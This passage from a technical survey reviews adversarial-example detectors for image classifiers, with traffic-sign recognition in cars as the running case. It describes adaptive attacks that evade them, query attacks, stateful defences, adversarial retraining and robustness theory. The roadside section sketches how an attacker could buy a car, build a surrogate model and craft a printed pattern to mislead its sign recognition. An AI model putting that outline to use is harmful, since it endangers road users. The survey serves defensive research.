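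| Detector | Data | Static Carlini-Wagner attack | Adaptive attack | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 98.5% detected | 100% success | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 98% detected | 100% success | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Branch (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, 28% false positives | Evaded | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | MNIST | Detected | Evaded | 2.05 → 3.81 |
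| Dropout (Feinman) | MNIST | 75% detected | 98% success | 2.05 → 3.68 |

Grosse's detector caught nearly every static attack but no adaptive ones, even though the adaptive attacks changed the image only 10% more. The other networks trained to recognise attacks did no better. Evading Metzen's branch required 34% more change, but the attacked images still looked identical to the originals.

Several detectors had already failed against the static attack. On CIFAR-10, Grosse's and Gong's detectors reached a 70% detection rate only at a false positive rate of 40%. The MMD test showed no significant difference between clean and attacked sets of 100 MNIST digits, or even between sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Kernel density estimation failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial examples lay in a denser region than the clean images they came from.

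The kernel density and dropout detectors were the hardest to evade on MNIST, where the attack had to change the digits enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the necessary L2 change about fivefold, to 1.1, but the change remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

### Attackers without the detector's parameters

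Keeping the trained detector secret does not reliably stop attackers. To simulate an attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training images in half. They trained one copy of Grosse's network on each half, attacked the first copy with full access, and tested the resulting images on the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average L2 change of 5.3. In the same experiment without a detector, the success rate was the same and the average change was 5.1.

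In this test, keeping the parameters secret more than doubled the change the attacker had to make, from 2.26 to 5.3, while the detector increased it by only 4%. The attack still succeeded without the parameters.

Other detectors gave similar results. Examples made against one copy of Metzen's branch evaded a second copy 84% of the time, and 98% of the time when the attacker changed the images 28% more. An attacker with 5% of the training images, none of which the defender had used, evaded kernel density estimation without any additional change to the images. Against the dropout detector, 90% of the examples transferred, or 98% with 15% more change.

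In all of these tests, the attacker's data came from the same benchmark as the defender's. Someone attacking a car would have to collect road images, which might not match the manufacturer's data as closely.

### How a badly chosen loss hides a weak detector

An adaptive attack can fail because the detector is strong or because the attack is poor. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector failed for the second reason. It used the merged classifier G, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Dropout measures how much the output probabilities vary, and probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, so no value of c worked.

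They then dropped the uncertainty score from the loss. Instead, they fixed several random dropout patterns, each of which gave an ordinary network, and searched for an image that all of these networks assigned to the target class. If enough networks classify the image this way, new random patterns will probably give the same result, and the measured uncertainty will be low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

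A weighted sum can also fail when both terms are well behaved. Let ℓ be negative when the classifier outputs the target class, and let s = g − τ be negative when the detector accepts the image. Suppose the attacker can reach three images within the permitted distance:

| Image | ℓ | s | ℓ + s | ℓ + 3s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 1 | −9 | −7 | Fools the classifier, but the detector flags it |
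| B | −1 | −1 | −2 | −4 | Fools both |
| C | 1 | −4 | −3 | −11 | Passes the detector, but the classifier is right |

Only image B is a successful attack, but no value of λ gives it the lowest total. Its total is lower than A's only if λ exceeds 4.5, and lower than C's only if λ is below 0.67. An optimiser that minimised this loss perfectly would never return B, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the detector had withstood the attack. If the loss is instead max(ℓ, 0) + max(s, 0), which counts only violations, image B scores 0 and the other two score 1.

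In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this problem perturbation waste. The attack uses its limited budget of pixel changes on a condition it has already met, while the other remains unmet. They add that the best weight may change during the search.

Recent results show how much the weight matters. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, published in October, describe a detector that combines three signals from an unmodified classifier:

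- an energy score, which summarises all the raw class scores;
- an estimate of how easily a change in the late features would overturn the prediction;
- the change in the output when the detector flips or crops the image.

Against ten static attacks on ImageNet photographs, TriScore had an average AUC of 0.62 to 0.72, depending on the classifier. This was the highest average among the 16 detectors compared, but it is still far from reliable.

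Gursoy and Mansard also tested an adaptive PGD attack with 40 steps and a limit of 4/255, half the usual one. They scaled the gradients of the classifier's loss and of TriScore to the same length, so that λ alone determined their relative weight. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier got wrong and TriScore accepted, at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Classifier | λ = 0 (static) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
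|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 |

With the best weight for each classifier, the attack succeeded on 86% to 99% of images. Researchers who tried only λ = 2 would have measured at most 31%. For three of the four classifiers, λ = 2 did worse than the static attack. That should have alerted the researchers to a problem, because an attacker who knows about the detector can always ignore it, so a good adaptive attack never does worse than a static one.

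Gursoy and Mansard expected that an attacker would find it harder to satisfy three signals at once than one, but they conclude from their results that TriScore does not withstand an attacker who knows about it. The images made to evade TriScore also evaded five simpler detectors at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not targeted those detectors.

### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues avoid choosing a weight by using a selective attack, in which each step pursues only one of the two aims. If the classifier does not yet output the target class, the step lowers L. Otherwise, it lowers g.

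Selective steps can still undo each other. Lowering L may raise g, so that the next step on g moves the image back to where it was. The orthogonal attack therefore removes from each step the part that would affect the other aim. Let a be the gradient of L and b the gradient of g. When the attack needs to lower L, it moves against

a⊥ = a − ( (a · b) / (b · b) ) · b.

The part it subtracts is the projection of a onto b. What remains is at right angles to b, so a small step along it leaves g almost unchanged. To lower g, the attack swaps the roles of a and b. (Read with the usual notation, the formula printed in the paper projects the wrong way round and does not give an orthogonal step, but the accompanying text describes the version above.)

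For an image with only two pixels, suppose a = (5, 1) and b = (−1, 1). Then a · b = −4 and b · b = 2, so the projection of a onto b is −2 · (−1, 1) = (2, −2). Subtracting it gives

a⊥ = (5, 1) − (2, −2) = (3, 3),

and (3, 3) · (−1, 1) = 0, as required. The next table compares this step with three others, using a step size of 0.1 and treating both functions as linear.

| Step direction (before reversing the sign) | Change in L | Change in g |
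|---|---|---|
| a alone, (5, 1) | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| Joint loss with λ = 1, (4, 2) | −2.2 | +0.2 |
| Joint loss with λ = 10, (−5, 11) | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Orthogonal step, (3, 3) | −1.8 | 0 |

If the weight λ is low, the anomaly score g still rises, but if it is high, the classifier's loss L rises and the image moves back towards its correct label. The orthogonal step lowers L without raising g. In this example, it equals a joint-loss step with λ = 2, so the method in effect chooses a new weight at every step from the angle between the gradients.

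Bryniarski and colleagues tested both attacks on four detectors that no one had previously broken:

- The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training that are easy for an attack to find, then looks for their traces in the activations.
- Dense layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations.
- The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier with a second one that first applies a wavelet transform to the image.
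- The steganalysis detector uses methods for finding hidden messages and looks at differences between neighbouring pixels.

The first three tests used CIFAR-10 and the last used ImageNet. An attack succeeded if the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class and the detector accepted the image. The false positive rate was 5% and the L∞ limit was 0.01, about a third of the usual limit.

| Detector | Success in the original study | Selective attack | Orthogonal attack |
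|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis | At most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | Not tested | 98.8% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, at least one of the two attacks succeeded every time against each detector. Even with a threshold so strict that it rejected half of all clean images, the better attack succeeded 62% to 98% of the time.

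The evidence on steganalysis is slightly weaker than the rest because Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote that detector and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network, so they tested its features rather than the exact published system. The orthogonal attack is not always the better one, and it had a lower success rate against dense layer analysis. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the projection removes movement that would have helped with both aims, which may explain this result.

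### Imitating clean images

Some attackers ignore the anomaly score and instead make adversarial images match clean ones on the property the detector measures. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) describes such an attack on the log-odds test, which adds noise to an image and checks whether its raw scores drift towards another class.

The paper that introduced that test suggested that an attacker would need to make examples that still fool the classifier when noise is added. Hosseini and colleagues made such examples on CIFAR-10, and the test still caught 48.8% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. The class the attacker wants can keep the highest score under noise while the scores still shift in a way the test detects.

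Their own method, the logit mimicry attack, targets the scores directly:

1. For each class, average the raw scores of clean images that the classifier assigns to it. Call this profile h.
2. Add noise to those images and average the scores again, which gives a second profile, h′.
3. Choose a target class t and use PGD to minimise α · ‖Z(x′) − hₜ‖₂ + (1 − α) · ‖Z(x′ + δ) − h′ₜ‖₂, where δ is random noise and α = 0.25.

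In the earlier example, the test detected the attacked stop sign because noise changed the gap between its "stop" and "speed limit" scores by 1.5, compared with an average of 0.3 for clean speed-limit signs. Suppose clean speed-limit signs average 1 for "stop" and 9 for "speed limit" without noise, and 1.2 and 8.9 with noise. If the attacker makes the stop sign produce the same scores in both cases, noise changes the gap from −8 to −7.7. That change of 0.3 equals the clean average, so the test does not flag the sign.

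The test caught only 2.2% of mimicry attacks at the noise level where it had caught 99.9% of static attacks, and even fewer at the other three levels. Hosseini and colleagues also trained a small network to detect attacks from the same scores. It caught 93.5% of the examples made to withstand noise but only 1.6% of the mimicry examples. Retraining the network on mimicry examples helped only until the attacker adapted again.

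Mimicry also works on hidden layers. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) tested it on several detectors that measure distances between features. Borji changed CIFAR-10 pictures so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, while a ResNet-18 classifier kept giving the original, correct label. These are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, but the results still bear on evasion because the attacker has to lower a detector's score while controlling the classifier's output.

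A Mahalanobis detector flagged every image from an attack that was not adapted to evade it. When Borji added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's loss with a weight of 0.001, the detector flagged none. The classifier still gave the intended label at least 99% of the time for weights up to 0.02, but only 77% of the time at 0.05. A second detector, fitted to different images, also flagged none, so the attacker needs to know only the type of detector.

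Borji then tested four detectors together. Three used the Mahalanobis distance: one with a covariance matrix shared by all classes, one with a separate matrix for each class, and one on an earlier layer. The fourth measured the angle between an image's features and those of its nearest neighbours. Attacking the first detector alone also reduced the second's detection rate to 0% and the third's to 22%. Including the earlier layer in the attack reduced all three rates to 0%. The nearest-neighbour detector flagged none of these images, even when the attack was not adapted to evade detection.

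The detector with a separate matrix for each class at first flagged every adaptive example, but only because its threshold was too low. The threshold had been set on the same clean images used to fit the detector, and those images score lower than new ones. As a result, the detector also flagged 77% of new clean images, or about 23 false alarms a second from a camera running at 30 frames a second. When the threshold was set on separate clean images, the false positive rate fell to 4%, and the detector caught none of the adaptive examples.

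### Why tests by a detector's own developers fall short

Developers have known since 2017 that they should test their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from leading conferences, including the log-odds test and other detectors, and got past every one, although almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack.

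Tramèr and colleagues found no need for new techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were usually simpler than the ones the developers had used. Where a defence combined many components, they often found that only one or two mattered and attacked those. They also checked that the loss was consistent, meaning that a better value always indicates a stronger attack. The weighted sum that ranked image B last in the example above fails this check.

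Attackers can also work around a missing gradient, which defenders often mistake for protection. If a component rounds, compresses or sorts its input, the attacker can run it normally in the forward pass and replace it with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If a filter changes the image only slightly, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the filter were not there. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If these methods fail, an attack that uses only the outputs may succeed.

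Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking detectors by matching the input's hidden features to those of a clean image from another class, as Gan and colleagues did against Ptolemy. This attack needs no access to the detector's score, so it works even if that score has no gradient.

No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If they are right, a detector that withstands a standard set of attacks may still have a weakness that is obvious only to someone who has studied its design.

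### What an attacker at the roadside can do

Nearly all of these attackers had full access to the protected model and could set every pixel of the input image. An attacker who uses a sticker or projector to mislead passing cars has neither advantage. Printing limits how the attacker can change the image, and adaptive patches lose some of their effectiveness as they become stealthier. Lack of access is a weaker obstacle, because car makers sell the same perception system to thousands of customers.

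An attacker could buy the same model of car, or just its camera unit, and show it road images on a screen. If the dashboard displays the speed limit the car has read, the attacker gets a label for each image. With enough labelled images, the attacker can train a surrogate, a network that imitates the car's, and attack it with full access to its gradients. The attacker would also train a substitute for the detector and optimise a pattern against both networks. They would then print the pattern and test it on the purchased car before using it on the road.

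Carlini and Wagner's transfer results suggest that this could work, but it is probably harder than those results make it look. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that the surrogate's training data must closely resemble the target's and that surrogates for complex models take a lot of computing power to train. The pattern must also still work when the view is real instead of simulated.

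Alternatively, the attacker can skip the surrogate and query the purchased system directly. Two such attacks, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, use only a classifier's labels. They make many small changes to an image to find where the label flips, then use the results to reduce the difference from the original image. Lee and colleagues report that without a defence, the boundary attack needs about 30,000 to 35,000 queries per adversarial example, and HopSkipJump about 20,000 to 24,000. At 30 images a second, that would take 11 to 19 minutes. A printed pattern has to work from many angles and distances. If the attacker tested each candidate in 50 simulated views, 20,000 candidates would take about nine hours, which is still practical for someone who owns the car.

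A detector makes this search only slightly harder if the attacker can see when it raises an alarm. The attacker can treat an alarm as one more label and look for images that get the intended label instead. Manufacturers could make this harder by not displaying alarms, but the car may still reveal them by slowing down or no longer showing the speed limit.

### Monitoring queries

Query attacks have a weakness of their own, because they need thousands of nearly identical images. Defences that exploit this remember past inputs and look for a suspicious series instead of judging each image alone. Blacklight, published in 2022, is a well-known example for online image classifiers:

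1. It rounds each pixel value coarsely, so that small changes usually disappear.
2. It slides a window across the image and computes a hash, a short code, for each position.
3. It compares a random selection of these codes with the codes of earlier queries from all users.
4. It flags the query if many of them match.

Lee and colleagues produced adversarial examples that Blacklight did not flag by combining the boundary attack with a simple change to the image. They changed one randomly chosen pixel in each window by a full rounding step, which changes the window's hash while leaving most of the image untouched.

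Their successor rounds more coarsely and adds a secret random offset, so the attacker cannot easily predict which changes will alter the codes. When it finds at least 15 similar queries, it also tests whether the probability the classifier gave to the first image's predicted class is correlated from one query to the next. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so this probability tends to shift steadily, whereas it should vary at random across similar but unrelated images.

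Lee and colleagues tested both systems on 100 series of images from attacks and 100 from harmless camera footage, with 50 images in each series. The table shows how many series each system flagged.

| System | Attacks, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet | Harmless footage, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 53 / 41 | 0 / 0 |
| Successor | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |

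They also used OARS, an attack that learns how much random noise it must add to avoid a similarity check. It succeeded against default Blacklight on 35% to 55% of ImageNet images, but never against the successor within 50,000 queries. The successor took roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds per query on a server processor and used about 25 megabytes, so its running time and memory use would not rule it out in a car.

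A bigger problem is that a car's owner controls the hardware that stores the query history. An online service receives every query on its own computers and can block the attacker's account. A car's owner can run the queries in a garage, disconnect the vehicle from the network and reset or replace the memory that holds the history. A service could also notice an attacker collecting labels to train a surrogate model, although varied road photographs would not look like a series of similar queries. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker can query it as often as necessary without sending anything to the manufacturer.

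A car's camera normally produces series of similar images, and Blacklight's default settings flagged almost every such series of harmless footage. The successor avoided these false alarms on footage in which the class probability varied at random. But as a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows in the image and the classifier's confidence usually rises steadily. The successor treats this kind of trend as evidence of an attack, so it could raise an alarm at ordinary signs. Once the sticker is finished, the attacker needs no further series of queries to use it against a passing car.

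## Training against adaptive attacks, and what theory allows

Most of the detectors that adaptive attacks defeated were not trained on such attacks. The obvious remedy is to attack the detector, add the resulting examples to its training data and repeat. Metzen and colleagues did this with their detector branch in 2017, but later attacks evaded it.

### Rounds of attack and retraining

In 2019, Hosseini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 detector on logit mimicry examples. The detector's only inputs were 20 numbers: the classifier's ten raw scores for an image and the average of each score over noisy copies of that image. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 62.7% of new logit mimicry examples, but 1.7% when the attack also lowered the detector's own score.

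Hosseini and colleagues then ran 25 rounds of retraining. In each round, they made 1,000 adaptive examples against the current detector, then trained it for five epochs on these and 1,000 clean images. The final detector caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry examples but only 2.9% of new adaptive ones, fewer than it would have caught by flagging images at random. They conclude that the scores of clean and adversarial images are not fundamentally different. An attacker who controls 3,072 pixel values can produce almost any set of 20 scores, so the experiment is stronger evidence against detectors that read only the scores than against retraining in general.

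Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, retrained detectors that see the whole image. Each detector is a standard image network with two outputs, clean and adversarial. Their method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for detector weights φ that solve

min_φ E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ( L_cls(x + δ, y) + L_det(x + δ, "adversarial") ) ].

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the perturbation δ that makes the classifier most wrong about the label y and the detector most wrong about whether the image was attacked, and the outer minimum represents the defender. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so RADAR approximates it with the orthogonal attack. For every batch of clean images, RADAR makes adversarial copies against the current detector, mixes the two sets in equal numbers and updates the detector.

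The table shows how often attacks fooled both networks, averaged over six detectors, at a false positive rate of 5%. The perturbation limit was 16/255, twice the usual one. Each cell gives the result for the orthogonal attack, then the selective one.

| Dataset | Before RADAR | After RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84% / 85% | 1% / 2% |
| SVHN | 98% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 98% / 99% | 0% / 0% |

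Before retraining, these detectors separated static PGD examples from clean images perfectly. After retraining, they usually also reached an AUC of at least 0.99 when the attack targeted a classifier they had not trained with.

Other results in the same study suggest that the attacks were too weak to support these figures. The detectors generally did better as the perturbation limit rose. In one comparison, the system withstood 99.2% of attacks at a limit of 0.01 and 99.8% at 8/255 (about 0.03). Any change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so the best attack should succeed at least as often under the larger limit. If attacks succeed less often as the limit rises, they are missing adversarial examples that exist.

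The step size may be part of the reason. Lapid and colleagues moved each pixel by 0.03 per step. At a limit of 0.01, the permitted range is 0.02 wide, so a signed step of 0.03 always moves a pixel to one end of the range. If they kept that step size for this test, the attack could produce only images in which nearly every pixel had changed by exactly the maximum, the regular pattern that makes FGSM easy to detect.

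### A second network that checks the label

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) reports much lower but more believable detection rates. Its detector is the verifier described at the start, which checks the classifier's label. The verifier begins as a copy of the protected classifier and then learns to classify attacked images correctly.

For each training image x with label y, the method picks a wrong target class r and searches within 8/255 of x for an image u that minimises

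L(f(u), r) − L(v(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r),

where f is the classifier, v the verifier and L the usual classification loss. The first term pulls the classifier towards the wrong class, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct one. G measures how far the classifier's hidden activations are from the "signature" of class r, a set of up to 256 activations that best distinguish real members of the class from attacked images. Including G produces attacks that look normal inside the network.

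The verifier then trains on the loss

L(v(x), y) + 1.5 · L(v(u), y) + 0.5 · KL(f(x)‖v(x)).

The last term keeps its outputs on clean images close to the classifier's. The system needs the signatures only during training.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier against four adaptive attacks. They used only PGD in training. The third attack starts from examples made by AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and refines them against the verifier. The table gives bypass rates at a false positive rate of 5.1% to 5.6%.

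| Dataset | PGD | APGD | AutoAttack, refined | Carlini-Wagner style (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 57.5% | 57.1% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

They also attacked four simpler detectors, each with PGD aimed at its own score. The detectors used the classifier's confidence, an energy score, a simplified Mahalanobis distance and a logistic model of hidden activations. On CIFAR-10, 98% to 100% of attacks got past them. An attacker with full knowledge gets past the verifier 57% of the time, which is a real improvement but still more than half.

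The nearly identical results for the first three attacks show that the verifier does not depend on one attack algorithm. They are weaker evidence about how it handles unfamiliar attacks, because all three change pixels by at most 8/255. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the L2 attack's limit of 3.0 allows larger total changes than the verifier faced in training. On STL-10, the limit is stricter than in training, because changing every value in a 96 × 96 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 5.2. This probably explains why the L2 attack was the least successful on STL-10.

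Almost all of the benefit comes from training against adaptive attacks. Without that training, 99.8% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 got past the verifier. The signatures made the verifier more accurate on clean images but made detection worse. Removing them lowered the bypass rate from 57.2% to 51.1%.

Even so, the verifier classified only 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the original classifier. The lower accuracy does not affect the system's labels, which still come from the classifier, but it makes the verifier more likely to reject correct ones. Keeping false alarms at 5% then requires looser thresholds, which let more attacks through.

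The system also needs a full forward pass through each network. The two passes together took 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image and 1.4 milliseconds per STL-10 image. In a car, a verifier the size of the protected model would double the computation and the memory for weights.

### Secret randomness

A defender can also try to withhold information from the attacker. Keeping the weights secret does little, because examples made against a copy of a detector often fool the original, and a car's owner may be able to extract the weights from the car. Randomizing the detector anew for every image withholds more, because even an attacker who has the complete program can't know which version of the detector will examine the next frame.

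The attacker does know how the detector draws its random numbers, and can make K draws r₁, …, r_K of their own and minimise the average

L(x′) + λ · (1/K) · Σₖ g(x′, rₖ).

Random differences between draws largely cancel out in the average gradient. With 100 draws, the remaining noise is a tenth of a single draw's. The attacker thus looks for one image that passes most versions of the detector instead of guessing which version will run. Carlini and Wagner similarly searched for images that fooled many dropout patterns at once.

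Detectors often average out their own randomness too. The log-odds test bases its decision on a mean over many noisy copies of the input, 256 in the experiments by Hosseini and colleagues. That mean hardly varies from run to run, so an attacker can largely predict it.

Randomness can help if no adversarial image passes nearly every draw. Suppose the best image an attacker can find passes 70% of them. With an independent draw for each frame, it has only a 2.8% chance of passing ten frames in a row. However, more draws also produce more false alarms. If each draw flags a clean image 1% of the time, ten independent draws flag it at least once 9.6% of the time. AdROD's random copies of an object detector rely on a similar effect, although the patches used to test them were weak.

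### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that noticing something is wrong with an image is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly, if computing time doesn't matter. A detector that is robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust to perturbations of size ε/2.

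The proof treats the protected model and its detector as one function f, which outputs either a class or ⊥, meaning "rejected". The robust risk with detection at distance ε is the share of clean examples (x, y) for which at least one of these is true:

- f(x) ≠ y, so the system mislabels or rejects the clean image.
- Some x̂ within distance ε of x gets an accepted wrong label, so f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥.

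Counting a rejected clean image as an error prevents a system from scoring well by rejecting everything. For an ordinary classifier, the robust risk is the share of examples for which at least one image within the permitted distance of the original, including the original itself, gets a wrong label.

Suppose f has a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. Tramèr builds a classifier h from it as follows:

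1. Run f on the input x̂. If f accepts it, output the same label.
2. If f rejects it, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

The robust risk of h at distance ε/2 is at most β. If f is robust on a clean image x, it labels x correctly, and it either correctly labels or rejects every other input within ε of x. An attacker limited to ε/2 can only move x to an image x̂ within ε/2 of it. By the triangle inequality, every point within ε/2 of x̂ is within ε of x, so f accepts none of these points with a wrong label. The search around x̂ therefore finds at least one accepted input, because x is in range, and every accepted input it could find has the correct label.

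Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

To illustrate the construction, suppose an image is a single number, with a clean stop sign at 2 and a clean speed-limit sign at 8. The system f answers "stop" below 3 and "speed limit" above 7, and rejects everything from 3 to 7. It is robust at ε = 4 because an attacker can raise the stop sign no higher than 6 and lower the speed-limit sign no further than 4, and f rejects both values.

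| Attack on the stop sign | Answer of f | Range searched by h | Answer of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved by 2, to 4 | Rejected | 2 to 6 | "Stop", since f accepts only values below 3 here |
| Moved by 3.5, to 5.5 | Rejected | 3.5 to 7.5 | "Speed limit", since f accepts only values above 7 here |

The attack that changes the input by 2 is within ε/2, and h corrects it. The attack that changes it by 3.5 is within ε, so f detects it, but h gets the label wrong. Rejecting attacked inputs instead of correcting them therefore doubles the distance at which the system is safe.

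Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if the system rejects every input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. If an attacker changes a clean image x into x̂, at most ε away, and the system accepts x̂ as a speed-limit sign, then the classifier gives that label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where a robust classifier gives only the correct label, so "speed-limit sign" must be correct.

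Neither construction is practical. The search is trivial in one dimension, but for a CIFAR-10 image, trying only the largest and smallest permitted values of each color channel in each pixel would take 2³⁰⁷² attempts, a 925-digit number.

### The audit of published detectors

The theorem is still useful for checking claims, because it uses the trained detector as it is and needs no additional data. As far as anyone knows, a lack of data limits the robustness of classifiers more than a lack of computing time does. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained classifiers withstand every attack tested on their training images but fail on new images. A claim about a detector is therefore surprising if it implies a classifier more robust than any known, even one too slow to use.

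Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way. For each, he estimated

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + the classifier's ordinary error rate).

He then compared the result at ε with the accuracy of the best known classifiers at ε/2. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier would have been more accurate than any known classifier. The table lists seven detectors from earlier sections.

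| Detector | Data | ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 0.5 (L∞) | At least 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | At least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | At least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | At least 81% | 59% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | At least 66% | 79% |
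| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | At least 67% | 54% |
| Principal components | ImageNet | 10/255 (L∞) | At least 76% | 30% |

Most of the original studies had tested only static attacks, and the audit treats those results as if they held for every attack, though some developers never claimed that. One detector outside the table had been tested against an adaptive attack on MNIST with an L2 limit of 8.9. The average digit is less than 8.9 from the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace one digit with another. No detector could withstand the best attack under such a limit.

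Passing the audit is weak evidence that a detector can withstand attack, because the mimicry attack had defeated the log-odds test, one of the two detectors that passed, three years earlier.

The same calculation helps to judge the retrained detectors. With a VGG-13 network, RADAR had a false positive rate of 5%, missed no attacks at 16/255 and protected a classifier that was 94.2% accurate. Its robust accuracy with detection would be at least 89%, which implies a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's audit reached only 79% at 4/255. The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far has a robust accuracy with detection of about 30% at 8/255. That implies a classifier with about 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is plausible.

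### What the theorem leaves open

A detector can still protect against perturbations twice as large as a classifier can correct, which matters when the alternative is an undetected wrong label. By the converse, the 79% classifier can be turned into a detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, far above the verifier's 30%. That detector would be far too slow to run, and no one has shown whether a fast one is possible.

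The proof extends to detectors that use randomness, but Tramèr leaves open whether randomness at runtime can make models more robust.

The theorem also compares systems with the same evidence. If a detector uses lidar and the attacker can alter only the camera image, the theorem implies that a classifier with the same lidar data could be robust too, not that lidar is useless.

Patches are the most important exception for vehicles. The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which patch size does not. If one step alters a square in the left corner and the next alters one in the right corner, the result is two separate patches, not one patch of twice the size.

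### Certified rejection

A few detectors come with a mathematical guarantee for particular images that no attack within the stated limits can break. For pixel perturbations, a certifier computes bounds on a network's class scores over every image within a given distance of the input. The system accepts the input if these bounds show that the label can't change, and rejects it otherwise. This is a fast approximation of Tramèr's converse, but it rejects too many images because the bounds are loose and often fail to certify images whose label is stable.

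A network can be trained to reject inputs by assigning them to an extra class. The certificate has to show that every permitted version of an image gets either the correct label or the rejection class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) uses several rejection classes so that the network can assign different kinds of adversarial example to different ones. Adding classes did not work well on its own, so the training method includes a term that encourages the network to use all of them.

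The guarantees cover fewer than half of the images. Tramèr cites a certified detector from 2021 that protected 37% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, and a certified classifier that protected 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. At each distance, the detector protected about the same share of images as the classifier did at half the distance, as the theorem predicts.

*CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes two guarantees against patches. Certified recovery means the label stays correct whatever the patch contains. Certified detection means the system issues a warning for every harmful version of the image. Classifiers commonly achieve certified detection by covering different parts of the image in turn, with masks placed so that any patch up to a chosen size is hidden by at least one of them. The system warns if any masked copy gets a different label from the full image.

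Suppose every masked copy of a clean stop sign is still labeled "stop". If an attacker adds a patch that changes the full image's label to "speed limit", the copy whose mask hides the patch is still labeled "stop", and the disagreement triggers a warning. The argument fails if masking changes the clean image's label, or if the classifier already mislabels that image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certification to such images.

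### DetectorGuard's "detect or alert" guarantee

Object detectors need a different method because one image contains many objects. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, published the first guarantee against patches that hide objects. Their system compares an ordinary object detector with a second network that estimates only where objects are:

1. The second network computes each feature from a region of just 33 × 33 pixels, so a small patch can affect only the features near it.
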